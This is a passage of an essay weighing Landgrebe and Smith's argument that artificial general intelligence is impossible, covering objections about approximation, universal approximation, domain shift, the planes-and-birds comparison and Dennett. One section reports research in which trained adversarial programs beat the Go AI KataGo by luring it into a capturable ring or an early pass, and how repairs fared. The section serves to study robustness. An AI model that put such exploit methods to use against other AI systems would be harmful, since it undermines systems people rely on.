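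Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of what they mean by impossibility but offer no comparable proof. They write that complex systems do not fit "any known type" of model, and Rapaport replies that this is a claim about what people currently know.

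Landgrebe and Smith answer in the book that a new kind of mathematics would have to be a greater advance than the calculus, and that leading scientists, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled it out. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith makes the same comparison with the calculus and adds, "We are not holding our breath." That is a sensible thing to say about an unlikely advance, but not about one that would involve a contradiction. Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either.

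By 2026, Landgrebe and Smith put the point more carefully in places, although they still call AGI mathematically impossible. They claim that the relevant models are unobtainable in practice, not that the dynamics of a complex system would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole, even with the help of optimisation algorithms.

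This is easier to defend than an impossibility proof, but it is a forecast about human inventiveness, and the evidence for it is that people have failed so far. That failure is respectable evidence about equations that people write down, but much weaker evidence about trained networks. Landgrebe and Smith noted in 2019 that optimisation can produce models which humans could not construct explicitly and often cannot understand, so the limits of human mathematical insight need not limit what training can find. To rule out success by training, they have to rely on the claim that no sample of past language is good enough. At most, that claim shows that success is not guaranteed. Since they already accept language models as partial models of a complex system, the remaining dispute is over how good a partial model can get.

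## The objection that an approximation is enough

A partial model of human intelligence might be good enough. Rapaport makes this central to his case against Landgrebe and Smith, and his objection comes to this:

1. Human intelligence covers a range, since people differ in ability and all of them make mistakes.
2. A machine equals human intelligence if its abilities fall within that range.
3. An imperfect model may be enough to bring a machine within the range.
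4. Therefore AGI may be possible even if a perfect model of human intelligence is not.

Rapaport takes the first premise from his colleague Stuart Shapiro. He adds that there is no generic human brain, so a perfect emulation would have to copy a particular person's brain, which is not what AGI researchers are trying to do.

Rapaport's clearest example is self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith demand the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide, and deny that anyone can have it where complex systems are involved. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either. Self-driving cars might cause accidents of a kind that no human driver would, but he judges them by whether the total number of serious accidents falls.

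Rapaport says much the same about conversation. The book warns that a machine with an inadequate model of language might ask a routine question of someone who is urgently crying for help, or might miss a pun. He replies that people under pressure also respond badly in emergencies, and that people miss puns. But the comparison has to cover how often people and machines fail and how much harm their failures do. If people overlook one cry for help in a thousand and a machine overlooks one in five, the machine is not within the human range just because people sometimes fail too.

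Rapaport also argues that incompleteness is not in itself a defect. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that models and thinking must both ignore most of their subject, because otherwise the thinker would be overwhelmed by detail and unable to act. That is a good reason not to demand a complete model, but it doesn't show which details a machine can safely ignore, so the third premise remains a conjecture. Rapaport himself qualifies it with "perhaps", and he does not expect language models to confirm it on their own. He thinks they only appear to remember, reason and revise their beliefs, and would need to be part of a larger system with programs that do these things explicitly.

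### Does the argument need a perfect model?

Landgrebe and Smith replied that perfection plays no role in their argument. They counted 33 uses of the word and its variants in Rapaport's essay, and attributed them to his own fascination with perfection. They claim that human mathematics cannot model any complex system, including the one that lets a foraging parrot master a new situation without trial and error. In their view, nobody understands how the parrot does this, let alone how people talk intelligently, so nobody has any idea how to produce an emulation "at any level of exactness".

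They have a point about the wording. Rapaport says that by "adequate" they mean "perfect", but *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes the definition from their book, which explicitly allows approximation. Their definition of AGI does not require perfection either.

Other passages in the book fit the reply badly. In one that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to take over complex tasks from humans in natural environments. If "inexact" means "not exact enough for the task", the claim is true by definition. If it means "inexact to any degree", the claim is the demand for perfection that Landgrebe and Smith deny making, and it is false, because people perform these tasks with inexact predictions or none. A host, for example, does not need to predict what her guest will say next, because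 she can wait to hear it before answering.

Landgrebe and Smith distrust approximations because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to be about how long a computation would run, but Landgrebe and Smith more likely mean chaos, in which small errors grow by a roughly constant factor per unit of time. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 0.1% that doubles at every step. After ten steps the error is over 100% and the forecast is worthless. But if a new observation brings the error back to 0.1% after every third step, it never exceeds 0.8%. A participant in a conversation gets a new observation with every reply. Simon points out that NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home, although the motion of several bodies under gravity can be chaotic. Exponential error limits how far ahead one can predict, so it is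 a serious problem only for tasks that require predicting beyond that limit.

The phrase "at any level of exactness" is also hard to reconcile with what Landgrebe and Smith concede. They call language models partial models of a complex system, and in the reply that contains the phrase they grant that ChatGPT's output resembles that of a human intelligence to some extent, which is itself a level of exactness. They could answer that a partial model covers one part of human behaviour, such as syntax, and does not approximate the rest. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, agrees with them that AGI is impossible and argues roughly this. He says AI can emulate some subsystems and some aspects of language, but there will never be a complete AI language system. Yet a language model's replies have content as well as grammar, and we can also check how often the content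 is acceptable. A model can be incomplete in Fjelland's sense and still do well by that measure.

How good an approximation can get may also depend on the scale at which we describe the system. Gärdenfors (2024), in *Why AI won't take over the world*, largely agrees with Landgrebe and Smith. He says they are probably right that most natural systems are non-ergodic, but that they cannot prove it. He thinks it conceivable that we could describe an insect's behaviour completely even if we could not calculate what its individual cells do.

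Landgrebe and Smith have one argument that would make the quality of the approximation irrelevant. Whatever runs on a computer is a process in a logic system, so they conclude that it can only be a model of a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses what a model is made of with what it is a model of. A weather program follows strict rules but still models the weather. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a logic system can mimic some of a complex system's output without becoming complex itself. That is true, but their definition of AGI requires a machine to cope, not to be complex.

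### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Defenders of neural networks can cite a theorem that seems to settle whether a good enough approximation exists. Let *K* be a closed and bounded region of *n*-dimensional space, and let *f* be a continuous function that assigns *m* numbers to each point of *K*. Let σ be any continuous function of one number that is not a polynomial. Then for every tolerance ε > 0 there are a number of hidden units *k* and tables of numbers *A*, *b* and *C* such that

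‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ < ε for every *x* in *K*, where *g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*Ax* + *b*).

Here *A* and *b* turn the input into *k* numbers, one for each hidden unit, σ acts on each of them separately, and *C* combines the results into the output. A network with a single hidden layer and enough hidden units can come as close as we like to any continuous function, everywhere in the region at once. George Cybenko proved a version of this in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another that year.

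For example, take *f*(*x*) = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 1, and let σ leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The network's output is then a chain of straight segments, and each hidden unit can add a bend. With ten units, the chain can stay within 0.0025 of the curve over the whole interval, and with a hundred units it can stay within 0.000025.

Simon complains that Landgrebe and Smith sometimes treat this theorem as showing a limit of neural networks, when it is a remarkable achievement. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows the capacity to represent functions is not the bottleneck. They argue that it still does not help their opponents, because it proves only that a suitable network exists, covers only fixed functions on bounded domains, and assumes a stable target.

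They are right that the theorem is not enough. It guarantees that suitable values of *A*, *b* and *C* exist, but training on finitely many examples may never find them. So nobody can deduce from the theorem that training will produce AGI, or from this gap that it will fail. Only experiments can show how often training succeeds.

The ten-unit network also shows why the domain matters. If we give it *x* = 2, which is outside the region, its last segment continues in a straight line and the output is 2.9 instead of 4. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems have open, shifting domains, so a network would constantly receive inputs like this. But for text, the theorem's condition is easy to meet. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a length limit, so its set of possible inputs is finite, and every function on a finite set of points is continuous. Even a newly coined word does not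 enlarge the set, because the tokenizer builds it from existing tokens. But with 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 per text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of full length, and almost none of them will occur in training. So the difficulty is again whether training finds the right function.

That leaves the stable target, which Landgrebe and Smith say non-ergodicity calls into question. But non-ergodic data can have a stable target, as the two trick coins did. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) deals with sequences that come from a mixture of *N* ergodic processes, where each sequence stays with one process throughout:

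*Q*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₗ) = Σ꜀ *Q*(*c*) *Q*꜀(*x*₁, …, *x*ₗ).

Here *Q*(*c*) is the probability that the sequence comes from process *c*, and *Q*꜀ is the distribution that process *c* gives to sequences. The best predictor infers from the sequence so far which process probably produced it. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Before the first toss of a coin from the bag, the right prediction for heads is 50%. After three heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly one of the first kind, and the right prediction is about 79%. A network that has learnt this rule adapts its predictions to the coin even though the function it computes is fixed. According to *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, this ability to learn from the context is a necessary result of training on non-ergodic sequences. When there are very many different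 coins, the average loss falls as a power law in the number of tosses.

The target is unstable only if the right answer to exactly the same input changes. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time, so no fixed function can always answer it correctly. If the input also contains the date and the day's news, the input changes too, and a fixed function may be able to answer correctly. Landgrebe and Smith's worry about stability therefore holds for changes that the input doesn't reflect, and for processes unlike any in the training mixture.

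### What a shift costs

The simple inequality for risk under a distribution shift counts every difference between the two distributions, even one that has no effect on the model's errors. Domain adaptation theory, the mathematics of using a model on data unlike its training data, measures the shift more narrowly. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier *h* that gives yes-or-no answers, a source distribution *S* that supplies its training data, and a target distribution *T* on which people use it:

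error of *h* on *T* ≤ error of *h* on *S* + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

The distance *d* depends on the kind of classifier being trained. Two classifiers of that kind may disagree with each other more often on *S* than on *T*, or the reverse, and *d* is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on *S* and *T* that a single classifier of that kind can achieve. Estimating *d* from samples adds an extra term to the bound, and this term shrinks as the samples grow.

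A spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user illustrates both terms. If her email differs in kind from theirs, *d* may be large. If she counts as spam the newsletters that the others want to read, no single filter can suit everybody, and λ is large. If the filter misclassifies 3% of the original users' email, half of *d* is 4%, and λ is 2%, then it misclassifies at most 9% of hers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a related bound with a separate term for how much the correct answers differ. That term can be large even when the two distributions of inputs are identical, so checking that the new inputs look like the old ones is not enough.

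The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the shift grows. The theorem applies to conversation only by analogy, because a reply is not a yes-or-no answer. Still, there is some reason to expect λ to be modest for much of language. Ben-David and colleagues note that parts of speech, sentence structure and the expression of positive or negative feeling are largely stable across kinds of text, because they depend on general properties of language.

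Developers can also add new data. If a learner gives weight α to errors on target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples, the weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ). In the spam example, weighting both equally cuts the maximum difference from 6 percentage points to 3. But with only a few target examples, a high α makes the result depend on which examples happened to be collected. On a sentiment classification task, Ben-David and colleagues got better results with an intermediate weight than with source or target data alone. As Landgrebe and Smith could point out, the way people talk will have changed again by the time anyone has collected new conversations, but this matters only if conversation changes quickly compared with how often developers retrain their models.

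### Betting without predicting

In Peters's gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's whole wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and the typical player loses about 5% a round. Now suppose that the player may choose how much to stake, and stakes a quarter of her wealth each round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + ¼ × 0.5 = 1.125, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − ¼ × 0.4 = 0.9. Her long-run growth factor per round is

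√(1.125 × 0.9) = √1.0125 ≈ 1.0062,

which is a gain of about 0.6% a round. If she starts with $100, wins 50 rounds and loses 50, she ends with about $186. Someone who staked everything on the same tosses would end with about 52 cents.

She does well without predicting a single toss, because her policy suits the gamble. The process is still non-ergodic, since the average wealth of many such players grows by 1.25% a round, faster than her own. So a machine that cannot predict what a non-ergodic process will do next may still act well in it.

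It is fair to object that she knows the odds, whereas in real life they are unknown and keep changing. This fits Landgrebe and Smith's remark that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. If her chance of winning drops from 50% to 45% without her noticing, she loses about 0.5% a round. Below about 44%, no stake will make her richer in the long run, so she should stop playing.

But she does not need to know the odds exactly. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth, she gains as long as her chance of winning is above about 47.2%. If she stakes only a tenth, she gains less when the odds are even, about 0.4% a round, but she still gains as long as her chance is above about 45.6%. A smaller stake therefore gives her some protection if the odds have shifted. In conversation, asking a question might be the equivalent of a small stake. A machine that cannot tell whether its user is driving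 to Abbeville in France or in Louisiana can ask. But asking only helps if the machine recognises that it is unsure, and the gamble cannot show that machines do.

### Coping with a complex world

People get by in a world full of complex systems, and this might seem to show that they do something no computer can. Simon attributes to Landgrebe and Smith what he calls the coping argument:

1. There are complex systems that no computation can model adequately.
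2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, then we cope if and only if we adequately model some of these systems around us.
4. Therefore our brains are not computers.

He grants the first premise for the sake of argument and argues that "cope" means different things in the second and third. If coping means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the complex systems around us, then we don't cope, and the second premise is false. Nobody knows whether it will be raining in their street on a given afternoon a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and people alienate their friends by accident and vote for con men. If coping instead means getting by as people actually do, the second premise is true, but there is no longer any reason to accept the third, because a computer could also get by on rules of thumb without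 an adequate model.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that they never made this argument, and they agreed that it has the flaw Simon describes. Oddly, they added that premises 1 and 3 are both false for the reasons in their book, although premise 1 looks like their own thesis. They have not misquoted it, since the wording is the same in their reply and in Simon's paper. They also cannot reject it for being too weak, since if no complex system can have an adequate model, then some complex systems cannot. They most likely meant premise 2 instead of premise 1, since Simon's objection is directed at premises 2 and 3, and they had just agreed that, in the demanding sense, we cannot cope because there can be no such models.

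Even if Landgrebe and Smith disown the argument, the ambiguity affects what they say now. They write that the brain responds to non-ergodic processes in ways "adequate to the situation without any preparation". If "adequate" sets a high standard, people often fail to meet it. If it means good enough to get by, they must explain why no machine could be good enough too. Simon says it is very hard to name a human intellectual ability that computation couldn't support at least as well as any alternative anyone can describe. His claim gives them a reason to name one, though it does not prove that there is none. Open-ended conversation is their best candidate.

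Humans also learn from a limited past, so they have to meet the same statistical standard as machines. Evolution worked on a finite past too, and anyone who argues that it prepared people for new situations can no longer say that people respond without preparation. A better answer is that people keep learning, can ask others what they mean, and see the consequences of what they do. These are important advantages over a model whose parameters stay fixed after training. But they concern how a system gets and uses new information, and a machine can have some of them through the text of the conversation, access to tools and retraining.

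Gärdenfors says that humans and animals can respond immediately to new situations, though not always in the best way, whereas AI systems cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training. Giving people and AI systems the same unfamiliar cases would test this claim and show how much worse the systems do. The systems' lack of a guarantee that they will handle such cases well doesn't settle the question, because people have no such guarantee either.

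### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

Some physicalists argue that AGI must be possible because the brain is a physical system. The Church-Turing thesis, which goes back to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can compute any function an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about the physical world, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer.

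Landgrebe and Smith reconstruct the physicalists' argument in three steps. The brain is a finitely realisable physical system. It obeys physical laws, and in quantum mechanics the operator

*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/ħ)

gives the state of a closed system at time *t* from its initial state, where *H*, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies and interactions of the system's parts and ħ is a constant of nature. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can therefore simulate the brain as precisely as we like.

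They answer, in part, that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. They add that physics has only very incomplete models of nature, nearly all of which suit artificial or highly idealised settings. They are right that an argument from a conjecture cannot prove that AGI is possible, but this gives no positive reason to think it impossible.

Another answer is that the principle is useful only to someone who already has *H* and the initial state. For a brain, that would mean describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody has such a description or could measure the initial state. This is a strong objection to any plan to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it does not apply to language models, because their developers fit them to human writing without measuring a brain.

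Landgrebe and Smith also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, since it would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system. This is their weakest answer. Simon distinguishes between modelling a particular thing and producing a thing of the same kind. Meteorologists cannot say which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that does what hurricanes typically do. Similarly, a simulated brain could have human-level intelligence without making every choice a particular person would make. An exact simulation that received sights and sounds from the real world would be no better at forecasting that world than the person it copied, but it would be just as good at holding a conversation, and it would be an AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's definition.

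## What the comparison with planes and birds shows

Planes do not flap their wings, yet they fly faster and carry more than any bird. People who bring this up against Landgrebe and Smith mean that a machine may succeed in its own way, without copying human intelligence even approximately. Rapaport makes this reply as well as a separate one, that an approximate copy would be good enough. To support the first, he compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks that people could reach the moon only by ladder, points out that every ladder is too short, and forgets about rockets.

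### Where the comparison comes from

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin was using the comparison by 1977. He said that building a machine that thinks better than people does not require understanding everything about people: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly" (quoted in Rapaport).

The best-known similar comparison is about submarines. In *The threats to computing science*, a keynote address given in Austin, Texas, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) said that Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The University of Scranton's *Memorable Quotes from Edsger Dijkstra (1930-2002)* has "no more interesting" instead of "about as relevant", and "a computer" instead of "machines". Dijkstra returned to the theme in an essay that van Tuyl (2012) translated into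 English as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*.

Dijkstra's remark is a complaint, though it is easily mistaken for a defence of thinking machines. In the address, he lists Turing's question of whether machines can think among the things that confused the young field, together with John von Neumann's analogies between computers and brains, and he spends much of the address attacking inflated expectations of computers. In *Computing Science* he treats describing inanimate objects in human terms as a sign of professional immaturity. He meant that nothing important to computing depends on the answer to Turing's question. English speakers say that planes fly but not that submarines swim, while Russian has a verb that covers both swimmers and ships, but shipbuilders learn nothing about ships from this difference in usage.

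Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that people achieved artificial flight once they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that aeronautical engineers do not try to build a machine that other pigeons would mistake for a pigeon. The Wright brothers did take one useful idea from birds, though they did not try to copy the whole bird. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds keep their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the brothers' gliders had wings that twisted too.

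The conference paper *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) asks whether intelligence is possible without the mechanisms of the human brain, as flight is possible without those of a bird. It recommends human-like designs where they help, such as when people need to interpret a system or work with it, and openness to other designs elsewhere. It also asks how we could predict the behaviour of an AI that doesn't think as we do. This difficulty is a drawback of succeeding by different means, because a machine that works differently may also fail in ways nobody expects.

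### The argument, and what it denies

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Whether something flies depends on what it achieves in the air, not on how it achieves it.
2. Planes achieve it by different means from birds.
3. Cognitive tasks are like flight in both respects: success depends on the result, and different means can produce it.
4. Therefore a machine may equal or surpass people at cognitive tasks without working as people do.

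The conclusion is not specifically about understanding, so it counts against the claim that surpassing humans at tasks requires understanding only if we add that understanding is one of the human means a machine can do without.

The argument directly contradicts Landgrebe and Smith, who claim in their book that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and who reject strategies that do not emulate human intelligence. Rapaport answers by distinguishing simulation from emulation. When a person's behaviour computes some function *f*, a machine *simulates* that behaviour if it also computes *f*, by whatever method. It *emulates* the behaviour if it computes *f* in the same way, with the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. A child who works out 6 × 7 by adding up six sevens simulates a child who remembers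 the answer from a table, but does not emulate her. Rapaport sees simulation and emulation as the two ends of a spectrum, and says that most AI researchers need only simulation.

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith use "simulation" and "emulation" much as he does, but this is doubtful. They define emulation as imitating one entity's behaviour by means of another, which does not require the imitator to work in the same way. If we take them at their word, they deny that a machine could even simulate human conversation in Rapaport's sense, because they think nobody can model the behaviour itself. Pointing out that a machine may use its own methods does not answer that objection.

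The comparison with planes gives a better answer, because a plane does not reproduce a bird's behaviour either. It flies a different route at a different speed and lands somewhere else. Similarly, a machine can hold a conversation while computing a different function from any person, provided that its replies are good.

Landgrebe and Smith can still say that conversation differs from flight in one important way. A plane has to cope with air, but a machine in conversation has to cope with people, and whether its reply is good depends on how they will take it. The machine therefore needs some model of people, though this is a model of its audience rather than a blueprint for the machine, and it need not be exact. For conversation, then, the argument from planes partly depends on the objection that an approximation is enough.

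### Is understanding more like flapping or more like lift?

The first premise is hard to dispute for flight. Despite borderline cases such as flying fish, people broadly agree on what flies, and they can tell that a plane flies without looking inside it. Some cognitive tasks have an equally clear criterion. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and an insurer can count the claims that a machine handles wrongly. Conversation has no equivalent of winning, so the third premise is weaker there.

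People agree even less about understanding. "Understand" works much like "fly" only on the ability account, where results determine whether something understands. This disagreement doesn't affect the argument as long as it concludes only that machines may perform well. But anyone who goes on to infer that machines understand from the fact that planes fly is assuming the ability account.

The second premise is true, but planes and birds have more in common than it suggests. The lift on a wing is

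*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*,

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. In level flight the lift must equal the weight. Take a gull that weighs 1 kg and has 0.2 square metres of wing, and an airliner that weighs 70 tonnes and has 120 square metres. If *C* is 0.6 for both and they are near sea level, the gull needs to glide at about 12 metres per second and the airliner needs about 126. Engineers dropped the feathers and the flapping, but they kept the wing and the principle that makes it work.

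Understanding could be like flapping or like lift. If it is like flapping, it is just the way humans happen to do things, and a machine can do without it. If it is like lift, anything that succeeds at open-ended tasks must have it, whatever it is made of. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in having a good internal model can plausibly say it is like lift. The comparison would then support the requirement claim, and we would have to reject the absence claim.

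A balloon rises because it weighs less than the air it displaces, so it gets off the ground by a different principle from a bird. Perhaps language models share a principle with us, as planes do with birds, or perhaps they work by a different one, as balloons do. We can't settle this from the comparison, because we would need to know how the models work.

### What planes still cannot do

In a satirical version of the comparison, a sceptic about "artificial flight" complains that no plane has ever caught a goat, thrown it off a cliff and eaten it, as an eagle can, or pushed the other eggs out of a nest, as a newly hatched cuckoo does. The sceptic concludes that the jobs of birds are safe. Planes changed trade and war without these abilities, and the satire mocks people who dismiss AI systems for lacking some human skill that nobody needs them to have.

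Even so, the sceptic has a point about generality. Planes outperform birds at the narrow task of carrying heavy loads quickly over long distances, but they don't land on branches, find their own fuel, repair themselves or raise young. If the claim were that planes equal birds at everything birds do, the goat would be a fair counterexample. AGI means general ability, so inferring it from a machine's success at a few tasks is the mistake the sceptic mocks.

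Planes also need people to provide runways, fuel depots and air traffic control, while a gull can take off from a rock. Landgrebe and Smith require that a machine converse without special effort from its human partner. A machine that did well only when people phrased their requests carefully and checked its answers would be more like a plane than a bird in this respect. It could still be very useful, but it would not meet their standard.

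### Jumping up and down

Landgrebe and Smith use their own flying example in reply to Anders Søgaard, who argued that language models have an "inferential semantics", concerned with the relations between words and sentences. They answer that these relations, as they exist in a machine, are only syntax under a new name. They call this redefinition of semantics an "Ersatz-definition", a substitute that makes a claim true. They compare it to defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and shouting "I'm flying".

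This complaint is reasonable when an argument reaches its conclusion by changing the meaning of a word. Whether Søgaard's argument does so depends on whether relations between words are part of meaning, which he and they dispute. Either way, the complaint is about the label. A jumper or a plane travels just as far whether or not we call the motion "flight". Similarly, if a model translates a contract correctly, the translation is just as good even if we agree to say that the model has no semantics.

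The example does bear on performance when somebody redefines the task. A company that said its machine had mastered conversation, and meant that it had passed a multiple-choice test, would be like someone who jumps up and down and calls it flying. The remedy is to keep to a measure that people already accept for humans. The plane passes such a measure and the jumper fails it. The important question about a language model is which of the two it resembles, and we can judge that only from its results.

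In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith say that neither translation nor classification requires semantics, though they don't say that machines translate as well as people do. But in 2019 they argued that a machine would have to understand insurance claims before its error rate could match a human's. They now need to explain why assessing a claim requires understanding when translating it does not.

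### Competence without comprehension

Dennett calls this kind of success "competence without comprehension", and he finds the idea in both Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produced wings and eyes although nothing in the process understood flight or optics, and a computer can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. He also contrasts a termite mound with a similar-looking church by the architect Antoni Gaudí. Gaudí had plans and reasons, whereas the termites follow local cues and none of them has any idea of the whole. Similarly, there is a good reason for a cuckoo chick to push the other eggs out of the nest, since it will then get all the food, but the chick does not need to know the reason.

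These examples refute the claim that every competence requires comprehension. The requirement claim is narrower because it concerns only open-ended tasks, and termites, which build one kind of structure, are not good at those. So a defender of the requirement claim can accept everything Dennett says about termites and still hold that competence without comprehension does not extend to conversation.

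The phrase also doesn't support the absence claim. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, much as a brain that understands things consists of cells that don't. On his view, a machine with enough of the right competences would have some comprehension. The comparison with planes is similarly neutral, because a machine that succeeds by non-human means may understand nothing, or it may understand things in a way unlike ours.

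### Go programs with a strange weakness

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Landgrebe and Smith grant that such a program plays better than people, but they deny that it is more intelligent, because they think it cannot find new solutions to unfamiliar problems. They therefore accept for Go that a machine can surpass people at a task without having what makes people good at it, which is the general point of the comparison with planes.

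Their reason needs qualifying, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and the programs usually handle it very well. Landgrebe and Smith must mean unfamiliar kinds of problems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a problem by training a second program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

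KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attacking program began with random settings and played against fixed copies of KataGo, facing stronger copies as training went on. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see its parameters.

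The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about passing and trained another attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

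The attacker plays poorly enough that human amateurs beat it, but people can learn its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then won almost no games until Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer,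 in case the old type relied too heavily on local detail. The table gives the win rates of attackers that used the ring trick, including one result from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
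| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions and newer attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the repairs, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Even so, each program still lost often to some attacker, and Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. An attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones needlessly.

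KataGo's main developer suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule breaks down on large rings. The vision transformer also lost, so the older type of network is not the only cause. Whatever the explanation, KataGo surpassed the best human players without reliably grasping something that a novice can learn in a short lesson. This is good evidence that a machine can surpass people at a demanding task without understanding it as they do.

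KataGo's losses to the ring trick are weaker evidence that it understands nothing about Go. People have blind spots too, and nobody can play a frozen copy of a human champion until they find a weakness. KataGo's losses after the repairs are stronger evidence. It had practised on many examples of the trick and still lost to variations that people find trivial, whereas a person who had lost a few games to the trick would recognise it in a slightly different shape. If understanding is ability across varied cases, KataGo understands much of Go but has a serious gap.

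The results support Landgrebe and Smith's warning that success on familiar cases does not guarantee success on others. They do not support the explanation that human affairs are too complex to model, because the failure occurred in Go, where the rules fix every possible position. They also make it less clear what "surpass" means. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that he had struggled with whether it still made sense to call such programs superhuman. KataGo surpasses people against opponents who play normally, but it loses to people who know its weaknesses. Planes can fly even though flocks of birds have brought down airliners, but engineers still want to know how an engine handles a bird strike. Similarly, anyone who claims that a machine surpasses people at conversation should say whether the claim includes conversations with people who are trying to make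 the machine fail.

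## How well language models now do on open-ended tasks

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would react badly whenever a conversation took a new turn, because they held that nobody can model dialogue mathematically. They thought most people would quickly sense that they were not talking to a normal human partner. People can now check these predictions.

The chatbots of the time seemed to support Landgrebe and Smith's view. They often replied "I don't know" or "I'm OK" because these replies are so common in recorded dialogues that they seem likely to fit almost anything. The chatbots also lost track of what had already been said, so longer conversations became incoherent. Landgrebe and Smith thought either flaw would immediately reveal that the speaker was a program. GPT-2, the language model they discussed, correctly answered only 4.1% of the questions on a test of facts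 such as which US state has the largest land mass.

They were more optimistic about narrow uses, and expected automated systems to satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests in the medium term, but said this had nothing to do with general intelligence. They thought only a machine with AGI could do social chat. They also said, without giving reasons, that Turing's original test is not a useful criterion for AGI. By their own standards, then, a machine that passes the test does not refute their impossibility claim, but it does count against their prediction that people would soon notice.

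### The three-party Turing test

In the test Turing described, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the human. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released their results in 2025 and added a longer version for publication.

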